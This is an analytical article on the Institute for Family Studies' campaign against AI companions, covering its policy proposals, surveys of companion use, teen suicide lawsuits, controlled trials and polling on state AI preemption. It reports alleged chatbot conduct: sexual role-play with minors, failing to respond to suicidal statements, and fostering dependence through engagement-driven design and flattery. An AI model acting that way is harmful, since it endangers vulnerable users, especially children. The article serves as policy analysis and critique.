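# The Institute for Family Studies and family-first conservatives on AI companions, child safety and state AI laws

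## The institute and its case for putting the family first in technology policy

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is an American think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia, that studies marriage, parenthood and family life and argues for policies to strengthen them. Since 2024 its scholars have also worked on artificial intelligence, especially AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used to act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. They argue that these products harm children and compete with courtship and marriage, and that Congress should not stop the states from regulating AI. Their position is a version of family-first technology policy, the view that lawmakers should judge technologies by whether they strengthen or weaken families.

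### The people and the money

Michael Toscano, the institute's former executive director, runs its Family First Technology Initiative. In *Putting Family First in Technology*, an interview with Bullivant that the institute published in 2025, he said the work began in 2019. He and Brad Wilcox, the University of Virginia sociologist who founded the institute, had met several dozen mothers in Richmond, who named their children's addiction to electronics as the biggest threat to their families.

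Toscano has since written or co-written most of the institute's publications on AI companions. He and Wendy Wang wrote a November 2024 survey report on young adults and AI partners. He wrote a sequel with Ken Burchfiel and Jared Hayden in February 2025 on young adults from intact families (in the institute's research, homes in which a child grows up with both married biological parents). Toscano and Hayden, a policy analyst, also wrote the institute's main statement about AI, *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a submission to the White House. Later that year, Toscano and Grant Bailey, a research fellow, wrote an opinion piece for the institute, *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them*.

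Wilcox has written little about AI companions, and the case against them is mostly Toscano's. Wilcox co-wrote the institute's 2022 brief on social media, but his own argument about AI concerns men's jobs. In May 2025, he and Grant Martsolf argued in Compact, a political magazine, that automation threatens working-class marriage because a husband's work matters more to a marriage than a wife's. One study they cite found that the risk of divorce rose by a third when the husband was unemployed but did not rise when the wife was. In an August 2026 Compact article, Wilcox and James Lynch mention companions only in passing, alongside gambling apps and cannabis, in a list of vices they accuse Republicans of protecting.

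The record on funding is short. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the Institute for Family Studies a grant for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI". The grant notice, *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), puts the amount at $550,000, and the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page places the award in 2025. The grant cannot explain the Institute for Family Studies' interest in technology, which began about six years earlier, but an organisation with its own aims in AI regulation does pay for part of the work. The Institute for Family Studies' *Family First Technology Initiative* page also mentions a Heritage Innovation Prize for work on children's safety online, but gives no sum.

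### Two terms: companions and preemption

Some companion apps are easy to recognise, such as Character.AI and Replika, which let a user talk for months with one invented personality. Tutor and Dorsey (2025), analysts at the conservative Heritage Foundation, write in *AI Companions Are Harming Your Children* that these apps typically remember past conversations, send unprompted messages, share pictures and make voice calls. But people can also confide in, or flirt with, a general assistant such as ChatGPT. For that reason, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) concluded in its *2026 AI Chatbots Report* that lawmakers gain nothing by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. A ban on companions would miss much of the conduct if it defined them narrowly, and would cover nearly every chatbot on the market if it defined them broadly.

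Federal preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states adopt stricter rules, as the federal minimum wage does, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter rules. The institute objected to ceilings before it took an interest in AI. In *Protecting Teens From Big Tech*, Morell, Candeub and colleagues (2022) criticized the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 partly because it blocks state lawsuits over children's online privacy while leaving large loopholes, and they called it "arguably worse than nothing". Toscano saw the AI moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to block state regulation of AI for ten years, as the same mistake on a larger scale.

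### The social media brief of 2022

*Protecting Teens From Big Tech* is the model for much of what came later. The institute published it jointly with the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington. Its authors were Clare Morell of that center, the law professor Adam Candeub, the psychologist Jean Twenge and Wilcox, with Toscano guiding its production. They argued that social media was a prime suspect in the rise of teenage depression and suicide after 2011, that Congress had failed to act, and that states should go ahead with five measures:

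1. Age verification, a requirement that a service check a user's age before giving access. Pornography sites would have to keep out minors and social media platforms children under 13, and a typed-in birth date would not do.
2. Parental consent before any website offers an account or other contract to someone under 18.
3. Full parental access, by default, to the social media accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds.
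4. A nightly shutdown of those accounts, for example from 10:30 pm to 6:30 am.
5. A private right of action, here a right for families to sue a company that breaks the law, with presumed damages, so that parents need not prove how much a particular violation cost them.

The online edition of the Institute for Family Studies' *Protecting Teens From Big Tech* includes a more drastic "bonus" idea, a complete ban on social media for everyone under 18. The paper argues that parents cannot solve the problem one household at a time, because when even a few children in a school use social media, the social life of the whole school changes, including for children who stay off it. It calls this a network effect and concludes that it needs a collective remedy. Much of the later argument relies on this reasoning.

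*Protecting Kids Online*, by Morell, Candeub and Toscano, counts four states (Utah, Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas) that passed parental-consent laws drawing on the brief within about a year. The three have a stake in that count, and they concede that some of the laws are weaker than others. After a court blocked the Arkansas law, they wrote a model bill centred on age verification and parental consent and meant to survive similar challenges.

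They did better in court on pornography than most observers had expected. The 2022 authors had admitted that Supreme Court precedent was against age checks and urged a state to pass a law that would challenge it. In June 2025 the Court upheld a Texas age-check law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Wilcox and other scholars had filed a brief supporting the law.

### From screens to AI

The move to AI came in two steps, both early in 2025. On 29 January, nine days into Donald Trump's second term, the magazine *First Things* published a manifesto by Toscano, Morell and three others. Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025), in *A Future for the Family*, argued that military, bureaucratic and corporate purposes had shaped American technology with no thought for families, and that public policy should now direct it towards them. Their ten principles go well beyond chatbots. They would:

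- treat disease rather than chase radical life extension or hasten death;
- support natural childbearing over surrogacy;
- protect sexuality from commercial exploitation;
- free childhood from social media and smartphones;
- oppose devices built on compulsive use;
- give citizens ownership of their data;
- favour repairable and open technology over distant control;
- prefer tools that raise workers' skills to tools that replace them;
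- revive production in the home;
- back projects such as crewed spaceflight over virtual substitutes for life in the body.

The third principle mentions AI companions only briefly, listing "AI sexual companions, and sex robots" alongside violent pornography and deepfakes. That phrase does not distinguish between children and adults.

Littlejohn, who also helped write the manifesto, thought it was new because it judged the form of technology as well as the content. Conservatives had fought over television, gambling and pornography for decades, he wrote in *The family and technology* (2025), but mostly over what appeared on the screen. By the newer standard, a chatbot could be a problem because it takes the place of a friend, even if a filter removed all obscene or dangerous text.

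The list of signatories, which had 28 names by February, shows how widely the idea had spread on the right. It includes Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, Oren Cass of American Compass, Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute, Governor Spencer Cox of Utah and Wilcox. No technology executive is on it, although the Institute for Family Studies' press release *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025) presented the document as an offer of partnership to the "tech right" that had helped elect Trump.

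In March Toscano and Hayden turned the manifesto into five recommendations, which they submitted in response to a public call for comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. The president should set up a Council on Technology and the Family. Federal agencies that fund or regulate AI should carry out regular family impact assessments. The government's AI research programme should include family well-being in its goals and people who understand families on its committees. The government should also pair automation with retraining and aid for displaced workers; drawing on Martsolf and Wilcox, they argued that jobs such as trucking sustain marriage among working-class men. Finally, it should protect minors from AI-related harms, including fake sexual images and chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners.

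The second recommendation comes with a set of questions adapted from a 1999 appropriations law, and a hypothetical app shows how useful they can be. The app costs $10 a month, remembers every conversation, messages users when they go quiet, offers romantic role-play and asks only for a birth date. Its users include a fifteen-year-old and a married man of thirty.

On whether the app strengthens or erodes the family's stability and safety, the worry differs for the teenager and the husband. A romantic script aimed at a child is reason enough to worry about the teenager's safety. For the husband, the worry is the marriage, and the institute's own later research is mixed, with regular users reporting more satisfaction with their human partners but less stability. The app erodes parents' authority because they neither know nor consent, though the answer would be different for a version with the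 parental controls of 2022. It also takes over some of the family's work by providing comfort and advice that parents or a wife might have given. This is the clearest mark against it, unless nobody at home was giving any. The effect on family income is trivial at $120 a year, but whether the benefits justify even that sum depends on how much good the app does, which is disputed. The last question concerns young people's responsibility and "the norms of rationality", and two honest assessors could interpret it in opposite ways.

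So the app does badly in the teenager's case and less clearly so in the man's. The questions cover the right issues, but they aren't weighted, and agencies have no guidance for when the answers conflict. Toscano and Hayden also meant them for research that the government subsidises, so a privately financed app might never be assessed.

### Why a chatbot might rival a family

The Future of Life Institute titled its May 2026 podcast interview with Toscano *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)*. The argument that chatbots rival the family has several parts, some much stronger than others.

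One concerns mutual demands, since a husband or a sister wants something back. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*, also from May 2026, Brian Willoughby, Jason Carroll and Toscano observe that with an AI companion the human alone decides what to talk about, how and for how long, and that the machine cannot make a sacrifice. Toscano adds in the podcast that a chatbot's "infinite patience" can harm a child's growth, apparently because children learn consideration from people whose patience runs out. Clay Routledge, a psychologist who studies loneliness, similarly concluded in Fortune (2026) that people feel fulfilled when they matter to someone, and that a chatbot does not need anybody. This is a persuasive account of what an AI companion lacks, but it does not yet show that people who use one give up human relationships.

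The commercial argument is stronger, since others outside the institute also make it. Willoughby, Carroll and Toscano say that companies design companions to steer users towards longer sessions and compulsive attachment. Bailey and Toscano point to the animated woman on Elon Musk's X who strips to lingerie as a reward for continued chat. Brookings, which has no stake in the family-first programme, likewise finds in *From bans to recalls* (2026) that AI companies often profit from engagement and foster dependence through human-seeming design and heavy flattery. But the objection is to a way of making money, so much of it would not apply to a company that earned nothing from longer sessions or had a duty to act in its users' interests.

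Children's immaturity makes both problems worse. Toscano and Hayden argue that minors lack the judgment to use such systems responsibly and may not be able to tell a chatbot from a person, and they cite the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user. They think children outside intact families are at special risk because a survey found that young adults from such homes are more open to AI friends and partners. This is rather indirect evidence, since the survey measured young adults' attitudes, not harm to children.

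The weakest part of the institute's case is its distinctive warning that AI will lead to fewer marriages and births. Toscano and Hayden reason that many young adults believe AI could replace human relationships, that this belief is a kind of despair, that people marry and have children when they have hope, and that marriage and fertility will therefore fall. They cite a survey for the first step and nothing for the others. A person can expect AI to replace romance for other people and still plan to marry. Bailey and Toscano also say that AI companions will find their biggest markets where marriage has already collapsed. If so, companion use is partly a result of the decline, and nobody yet knows how much it adds to it.

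### Minors and adults

The heading of the White House submission's fifth recommendation presents it as a way to protect minors. But under that heading Toscano and Hayden write that romantic and sexual companions "should not be permitted to come to market in the United States", which would ban them for adults too.

The claim about minors has support far outside the institute. Brown (2025), in *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK*, a libertarian polemic in the magazine *Reason*, agrees that companies should not design chatbots to get explicit with people under 18, though she thinks making this a federal crime would do more harm than good. She disagrees entirely with the institute about adults. She argues that most people want to feel desired in return, so a chatbot will remain an occasional diversion for nearly everyone. A small minority may prefer it to a human partner, many of them people who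 cannot or do not want to sustain a relationship. Brown writes that if it comforts them, "we should just let them be."

Some writers much closer to the institute's outlook agree with her that companions can give comfort. The Institute for Human Ecology's *AI Companions*, published at the Catholic University of America, accepts that many socially anxious or neurodivergent users report feeling less lonely in the short term. In BYU Magazine's *AI Boyfriend*, from the Mormon university where Willoughby and Carroll teach, a computer scientist cites research showing that companions can ease loneliness in nursing homes, and a colleague warns against "AI panic". But Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* cautions that frail old people may be especially likely to believe that the machine cares about them.

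The institute's reply on adult liberty, which Bailey and Toscano take from the technologist Jaron Lanier, is that once AI lovers become even slightly normal, life changes for everyone, including people who never use one. *Falling in love with AI?*, an essay in the Christian magazine WORLD, compares this with Ryan Anderson's earlier argument that same-sex marriage changed the meaning of marriage for all couples. Private choices do shift customs, including choices about divorce, pornography, remote work and staying single, but a free society bans very few of them. Bailey and Toscano also report, as good news, that most young adults already dislike the idea of AI romance. If the custom is holding without a prohibition, it is hard to see why one is needed.

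The same article's answer about lonely people is that companies will exploit them. Perhaps they will, and that would justify strict rules on manipulation, but not taking a chatbot companion away from a widower whose realistic alternative is television. Routledge's point that a chatbot cannot make anyone matter shows that an AI companion is worse than a friend, which few defenders of these products deny. So far, the institute has made a good case about children but a weak one for keeping these products from adults.

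### How far the social media analogy goes

Toscano's main reason for acting quickly on AI is the history of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. He told Bullivant that courts read the law so broadly that platforms escaped almost all responsibility, and that the companies were entrenched by the time parents understood the damage. In his view, the moratorium would have repeated "the Section 230 fiasco" for AI. Tutor and Dorsey draw the same lesson more bluntly, saying that the social media experiment failed children and that AI companions are a more invasive technology.

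Much of this also applies to AI companions. Some of the companies are the same, including Meta and X, and so is the incentive to hold a child's attention. Several of the 2022 remedies, such as the nightly shutdown and the private right of action, would fit companion apps with almost no change in wording.

The 2022 brief's best argument for overriding parents who would say yes is the network effect, which does not apply to AI companions. A fourteen-year-old who stays off Instagram misses party invitations, but going without an AI boyfriend does not exclude a teenager from anything classmates are doing together. Lanier's remark about normalisation is a much weaker substitute. Section 230 concerns words that other people post, whereas a companion's words come from the company's own system, so the company has a weaker claim to be a mere host. This helps the institute's case, since ordinary liability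 might reach chatbots without a new law, provided that Congress does not block the states. Parental access is also more intrusive with companions, because parents would be reading what the child took to be a confession rather than public posts.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) criticizes the remedies drawn from the analogy with social media. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank wary of heavy regulation, Ambrose says that many chatbot bills copy age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans that were already ineffective for social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The criticism is stronger against bans than against the institute's wish to let parents sue, because those lawsuits would depend on showing that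 a company broke a particular rule.

The largest difference is in the evidence. In 2022 Morell and colleagues could cite eight years of rising teenage depression and several randomised experiments, yet psychologists still argue about how much of the rise social media explains. There is no comparable series of data for AI companions. Virginia's legislative staff found the science on minors and chatbots limited, and *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), which came out of a Stanford workshop with researchers and AI companies, describes a technology that is moving faster than the research on it. Toscano would answer that it was a mistake to wait for the data on social media.

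## Surveys and case reports on who uses AI companions and what harm follows

Toscano and his colleagues began gathering their own data on AI companions in 2024, when YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 39 for the institute between 20 May and 7 June. Half were from Generation Z (27 and under) and half were millennials. Wang and Toscano (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* that 1% had an AI friend, another 10% were open to having one, and 57% opposed the idea or felt uncomfortable with it. YouGov put a question about AI romance only to respondents who were neither married nor living with a partner. Of these, 7% were open to an AI partner, including fewer than 1% who already had one, and 71% were opposed or uncomfortable.

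One per cent of the 2,000 people surveyed is about 20, and sampling error alone could have made it a dozen or nearly 30. Wang and Toscano nonetheless saw this result as the start of "a profound change" in human relationships. They may be right, but showing a change would take at least two surveys.

The survey's best-known figure is the 25% who believe that AI could replace real-life romance. YouGov asked how likely respondents thought this was, so the figure could include people who dread the prospect. It evidently also includes people who answered "somewhat likely".

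Single people who watched pornography every day were about twice as likely to be open to an AI partner as those who rarely or never did, but only a little over 10% of daily viewers were open to one. Among single people earning under $40,000, 64% were opposed or uncomfortable, compared with more than 80% of those earning $100,000 or more. Single members of Generation Z were more opposed (74%) than single millennials (67%).

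### Do intact families make a difference?

In February 2025, Toscano, Burchfiel and Hayden reanalyzed the same survey answers by family background in the Institute for Family Studies' *Young Adults From Intact Families Are Less Comfortable With AI Relationships*. They counted a family as intact if the parents were married when the respondent was 16. Of respondents from intact families, 61% opposed AI friendships, compared with 52% of other respondents. Opposition to AI romance, again measured only among single people, was 75% and 66% respectively.

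The three had expected people from intact families to be the least open to AI relationships, but they acknowledged that the data did not support this. Openness and use were very low among people from intact families and people from other homes, with no meaningful difference. People from other homes were less opposed mainly because more of them were unsure.

Adults from non-intact families were no more open to AI friends or partners than anyone else, which undercuts the warning about children from such families that Toscano and Hayden sent to the White House a month later. The article's fallback argument, that weak opposition today may mean a larger market later, is a reasonable guess. But the comparison doesn't adjust for income or education, which were also associated with attitudes to AI romance. The Colson Center published a Christian commentary on the figures under the title *Kids From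 Strong Families Less Likely to Fall in Love with Robots*. The title is wrong because the figures cover adults and measure openness to AI friends or partners, not falling in love. The Institute for Family Studies reposted the commentary under that title in March 2025.

### How many people use romantic companions

Far higher figures come from the Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University that promotes family, religion and constitutional government. Willoughby and Carroll, summarising their study in the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*, wrote that 31% of men and 23% of women aged 18 to 30 had chatted with an AI boyfriend or girlfriend. Among older adults, 15% of men and 10% of women had. According to the Wheatley Institute's press release for the study, *Virtual Valentines?* (2025), the survey firm Qualtrics drew the sample of 2,969 adults from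 its online panels to fill quotas for sex, age and race.

The figure of 19% for all adults is probably too high because the study deliberately included extra young people. The rates for each age group average to 19% only if nearly half the respondents were 30 or under. People that young make up about a fifth of American adults, so the national figure would be nearer 15 or 16%.

In May 2026 the two institutes jointly published a second study, *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), of 2,431 people aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. It found that 15% often chatted with an AI romantic companion and another 34% had tried it. Married respondents did so more than those who were only dating, which gives little support to the idea that companions are mainly substitute partners for people who never marry. Respondents named ChatGPT more often than any other platform.

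Fewer than 1% of single young adults have an AI partner, while nearly a third of young men have chatted with one. The figures differ mostly because the questions differ. A man who once flirted with a chatbot out of curiosity would count toward the second figure but not the first.

| Source | Respondents | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Toscano | Single adults, 18–39 | Already using an AI for companionship | Under 1% |
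| Wheatley Institute | Adults, 18–30 | Ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 31% of men, 23% of women |
| Gallup, as Willoughby and colleagues report it | Adults, 18–28 | Used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Partnered adults, 18–30 | "Often" chat with a romantic companion | 15% |

YouGov's question also probably missed some users. Respondents could choose only one of six answers, so a person who used a companion but had mixed feelings about it might choose "mixed feelings". The question also left out couples. Willoughby, Dover and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial connections*, the journal version of the first Wheatley study, that people in committed relationships were more likely than others to have romantic chats with AI.

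All this easily explains the gap between under 1% and nearly a third, but it explains less well why 10 or 15% report monthly or frequent use. Some of the difference may be real growth since 2024, and some may come from the Wheatley samples. When a habit is rare, a few careless or joking respondents can double the figure. Willoughby and colleagues did use attention checks and remove people who gave the same answer throughout. Still, 15% of their respondents described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above what national surveys usually find, so the sample may not closely resemble young American couples. "Often" is also vague, and the researchers say only that they believe it means at least once a month.

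The best guess is that about one young adult in ten uses a romantic AI companion fairly regularly. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) reports that more than a third of young men who have used one spend over an hour a week with it, which also works out to a little over a tenth of all young men. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for at least one companionship purpose in the previous six months.

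### Loneliness, secrecy and unstable relationships

In the first Wheatley study, more than half of the men who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes were at risk of depression, compared with 29% of other men. Among women, the figures were over 60% and 41%. Users of both sexes were also lonelier. Willoughby and Carroll wrote in the Deseret News (2025) that it was unclear whether companions lower people's well-being or unhappy people seek them out. They predicted that further research would find the apps leave users more isolated, as they think pornography does. Their survey could not test this prediction because it questioned each person only once.

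*Secret Soulmates* has the same limitation, although its findings on secrecy don't depend on showing cause. Among regular users, 30% said their human partner knew nothing about their AI use, and another 25% said their partner knew about it only somewhat or mostly. In the main text, 69% of frequent users who were hiding their use thought it important that their partner not learn its full extent. The executive summary applies that figure to users in general, which is a much stronger claim. The share of users who wish their partner behaved more like the AI also differs between the two, at half in the summary and 60% in the main text. Half of the regular users expected their partner to react well to the truth.

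To study relationship quality, Willoughby and colleagues compared the heaviest users, 9% of the sample, with everyone else. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, they estimated these chances of a high-quality relationship:

| | Heaviest users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| High stability | 28.2% | 42.4% |
| Good communication | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| High satisfaction | 56.9% | 49.3% |

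They describe the first result as a 46% lower likelihood of a stable relationship and the second as a 40% lower likelihood of good communication. But those percentages refer to odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The probability of high stability is about a third lower, and that of good communication is only about a tenth lower, falling from 82% to 74%. The 40% is accurate for odds, but most readers will take it to mean a much larger drop in probability.

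The higher satisfaction was limited to physical intimacy. Willoughby and colleagues suggest that chatbots soothe users who would otherwise have to settle their quarrels, producing a "fragile satisfaction" that later gives way. This is possible, but the results would look the same if people who had an active sex life and were considering leaving their partner were more inclined to try chatbots. The heaviest users also watched more pornography, which the models did not adjust for.

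Willoughby told the Deseret News that it was not clear whether poor relationships lead people to chatbots or chatbots make relationships worse, and that companions would not necessarily "single-handedly end dating". The same caveat about cause and effect appears in the report's executive summary, but under a heading that states flatly that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships". Nobody followed these couples to see who broke up. A study that did, starting before either partner had used a companion, would be much better evidence.

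### What is known about teenagers

None of these surveys included minors. The main source on minors is Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that thinks no one under 18 should use AI companions. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports the group's survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which the research organisation NORC carried out in April and May 2025. Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily.

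The survey's definition of companions was broad enough to include "digital friends or characters" such as those on Character.AI, and also ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them as companions, even just to chat about their day. Robb, the group's head of research, told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that some respondents might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Only 33% said they used companions for any social purpose, from practising conversation to emotional support. 9% said they used them for friendship and 8% for romance or flirting.

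Most teenagers did not seem to be replacing their friends with AI companions. Of those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with friends and 6% spent more time with the AI. But a third had taken something serious to a companion instead of a person, and a third had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did. Even a small percentage can represent many teenagers, since 8% of American teenagers is well over a million people.

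The numbers have tended to grow as others repeat them. The American Institute for Boys and Men writes that one in five teenagers spend at least as much time with AI companions as with human friends, but that figure covers only teenagers who have used companions. The share of all teenagers is about one in seven. IBTimes UK's *Are Teens Falling in Love With AI?* reports a Center for Democracy and Technology survey in which 19% of high school students said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI. Because the answer includes friends, several students could be reporting the same relationship.

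Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports newer data from a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. The survey asked about AI in general, so it cannot show whether companion use has risen from the earlier 72%. Among children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, including 29% of those aged 9 to 12. But only 5% of all children would go to a chatbot first with such problems, while 56% would go to a trusted adult and 32% to a friend. Among the least happy children, 16% would go to a chatbot first.

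Children who used AI daily were also more likely to feel lonely at least some of the time (54%) than those who used it less than monthly or never (33%). Common Sense warns that one survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonely, lonely children use more AI, or something else causes both. Whatever the cause, the pattern is worrying for parents because the children most likely to confide in a chatbot are also those most vulnerable to bad advice.

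### The deaths behind the lawsuits

The institute also relies on individual children's stories. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming emotionally attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its product to make children dependent, and that the chatbot had engaged her son in sexual role-play and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the judge did not find that the chatbot caused his death.

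Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had begun as a homework aid, become his closest confidant and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help and that he had got around its safeguards. No court had yet decided between the two accounts. A law covering only apps sold as companions would not apply to ChatGPT.

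In December 2025 the CBS programme 60 Minutes reported on Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in 2023. Her parents had also sued Character.AI. They say she told one of its chatbots many times that she was suicidal, and that the chatbot never led her to real help.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the Garcia suit and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlement does not establish whether the companies were at fault. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after the lawsuits, according to Robb's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a set of slides based on the teenage survey. If the company's age checks work, the allegations describe a product it no longer offers to children.

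Cases like these cannot show how often companions do harm, because millions of teenagers use chatbots and some of those who die by suicide will have used one whether or not it played any part. But chat logs record how a product replied to a child in danger, and a company can know that some replies are unacceptable without a national sample. A few well-documented transcripts are more useful for this purpose than another survey of attitudes.

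The evidence about company policy is even stronger. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The report showed that a large company had considered whether to allow such conversations and had wrongly approved them in writing. It did not show how many children had these conversations or what happened to those children.

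### What controlled trials add

To learn whether chatbots change people, researchers have to randomly assign who uses them and how. The largest well-known trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025, followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Differences between these groups were mostly small. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness.

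Campaigners most often quote the finding that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend with it, so this finding has the same weakness as the surveys. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare ways of using ChatGPT but could not show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

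Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton came closer to that comparison later in 2025. They randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. This is mildly reassuring about light use, but three weeks at ten minutes a day is very different from the months of attachment described in the lawsuits, and a small trial can miss rare but serious harm. Psychiatric Times (March 2026) noted that there were no long-term data on the psychological harms of AI romance.

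Both trials studied adults. Few ethics boards would let researchers give a lonely 14-year-old an AI girlfriend, but boards might allow a trial that pays teenagers who already have one to stop using it for a month. Economists have run similar trials with adult Facebook users.

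## What the institute's opinion polls show about AI regulation

Toscano also argues that, however much harm chatbots do, voters want AI companies regulated and Congress defies them when it tries to block state laws. The institute began polling on this in June 2025, while the Senate was considering the AI moratorium.

On 18 June, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation in Congress that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Toscano and Bailey reported in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* that 55% were opposed, 18% in favour and 27% not sure. Among Trump voters, opponents led supporters by more than 20 points. The institute's press release of 25 June 2025 put opposition at 44% among Trump voters and 65% among Harris voters.

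The question was fair but incomplete. It described what the bill would do, gave no arguments and let people say they were unsure. It left out the moratorium supporters' arguments that state rules could slow American AI in its contest with China and that national rules would eventually replace them anyway. Some respondents might have answered differently had they heard these arguments, though probably not enough to reverse a 37-point lead.

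### How 3 to 1 became 9 to 1

In September YouGov asked 2,000 adults four questions, and Toscano and Burchfiel reported the results in the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*. About nine in ten agreed that the law should ban companies from deploying chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. Similar shares agreed that families should be able to sue if an AI product contributed to harm such as a child's suicide or addiction, and that AI companies should owe their users a duty of loyalty. This is a legal duty to act in users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. At least 88% of both Trump and Harris voters agreed with each of the three proposals.

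The remaining question asked whether Congress should prioritize stopping states from passing AI laws that could burden technology companies and slow the industry's growth, or passing guardrails to protect children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Overall, 90% chose the guardrails, as did 89% of Trump voters.

It is surprising that one in ten respondents did not choose the guardrails, because the question set a company's growth against a child's life. It also made respondents choose between two aims that Congress could pursue in a single bill, by writing strict national rules for children's chatbots and forbidding states to add their own. Someone who wanted that bill could have chosen the guardrails, so the question cannot support Toscano and Burchfiel's conclusion that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states".

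The format also nearly eliminated unsure answers. In June more than a quarter of voters were unsure about the moratorium, but in September only two of 2,000 people answered "I don't know". Unsure answers returned in the next poll, so the public had not made up its mind over the summer.

For that poll, YouGov surveyed 1,000 people in November, when Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. The institute's press release of 21 November 2025 reported that 57% opposed the idea, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, with 32% unsure. The question mentioned "a military spending bill", so some people may have objected to the choice of bill rather than to preemption itself, but the result is so close to June's that this probably made little difference.

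The institute's article on the November result, *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, overstates the institute's findings in two places. Its highlights refer to majorities "across parties", but the figure for Trump voters was 43%. An endnote describes the September question as a choice between child safety and laws to "advance and subsidize the AI industry", but the question did not mention subsidies.

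Another pollster found the same jump within a single survey. For Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), Echelon Insights asked 1,022 voters in May 2025 about the moratorium, and 59% opposed it. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. When Echelon asked the same people to choose between protecting children online and avoiding regulation for the sake of growth, 86% chose protecting children and 7% chose avoiding regulation. Common Sense Media is not a neutral sponsor, since it was campaigning against the moratorium, but the comparison is useful because only the question changed.

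The June and November figures are therefore the better measure of opposition to preemption. Voters overall oppose it by about 3 to 1, and Trump voters by less than 2 to 1.

Pollsters who left children out of the question also found large majorities for safety over speed, which gives the September result some support. According to Gallup, 80% of adults want the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% would put speed first. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll in which registered voters preferred protecting the public to promoting innovation by 80% to 19%. Most Americans want AI regulated, but these results don't show which level of government they want to do it.

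### Polls for the other side

TechNet, a technology trade association, wants one national framework for AI. For its *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters in early June 2025 whether they would prefer "a single national development policy" or 50 states each mandating their own. Respondents chose the national policy by 71% to 29%, with no option to say they were unsure.

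Respondents then considered a series of statements, nearly all favourable to national rules, including warnings that a patchwork of laws would hurt startups and that China might overtake the United States. When Morning Consult repeated the question at the end, support for a national policy had risen to 76%. Linda Moore, TechNet's president, cited the higher figure in an article urging Congress to act.

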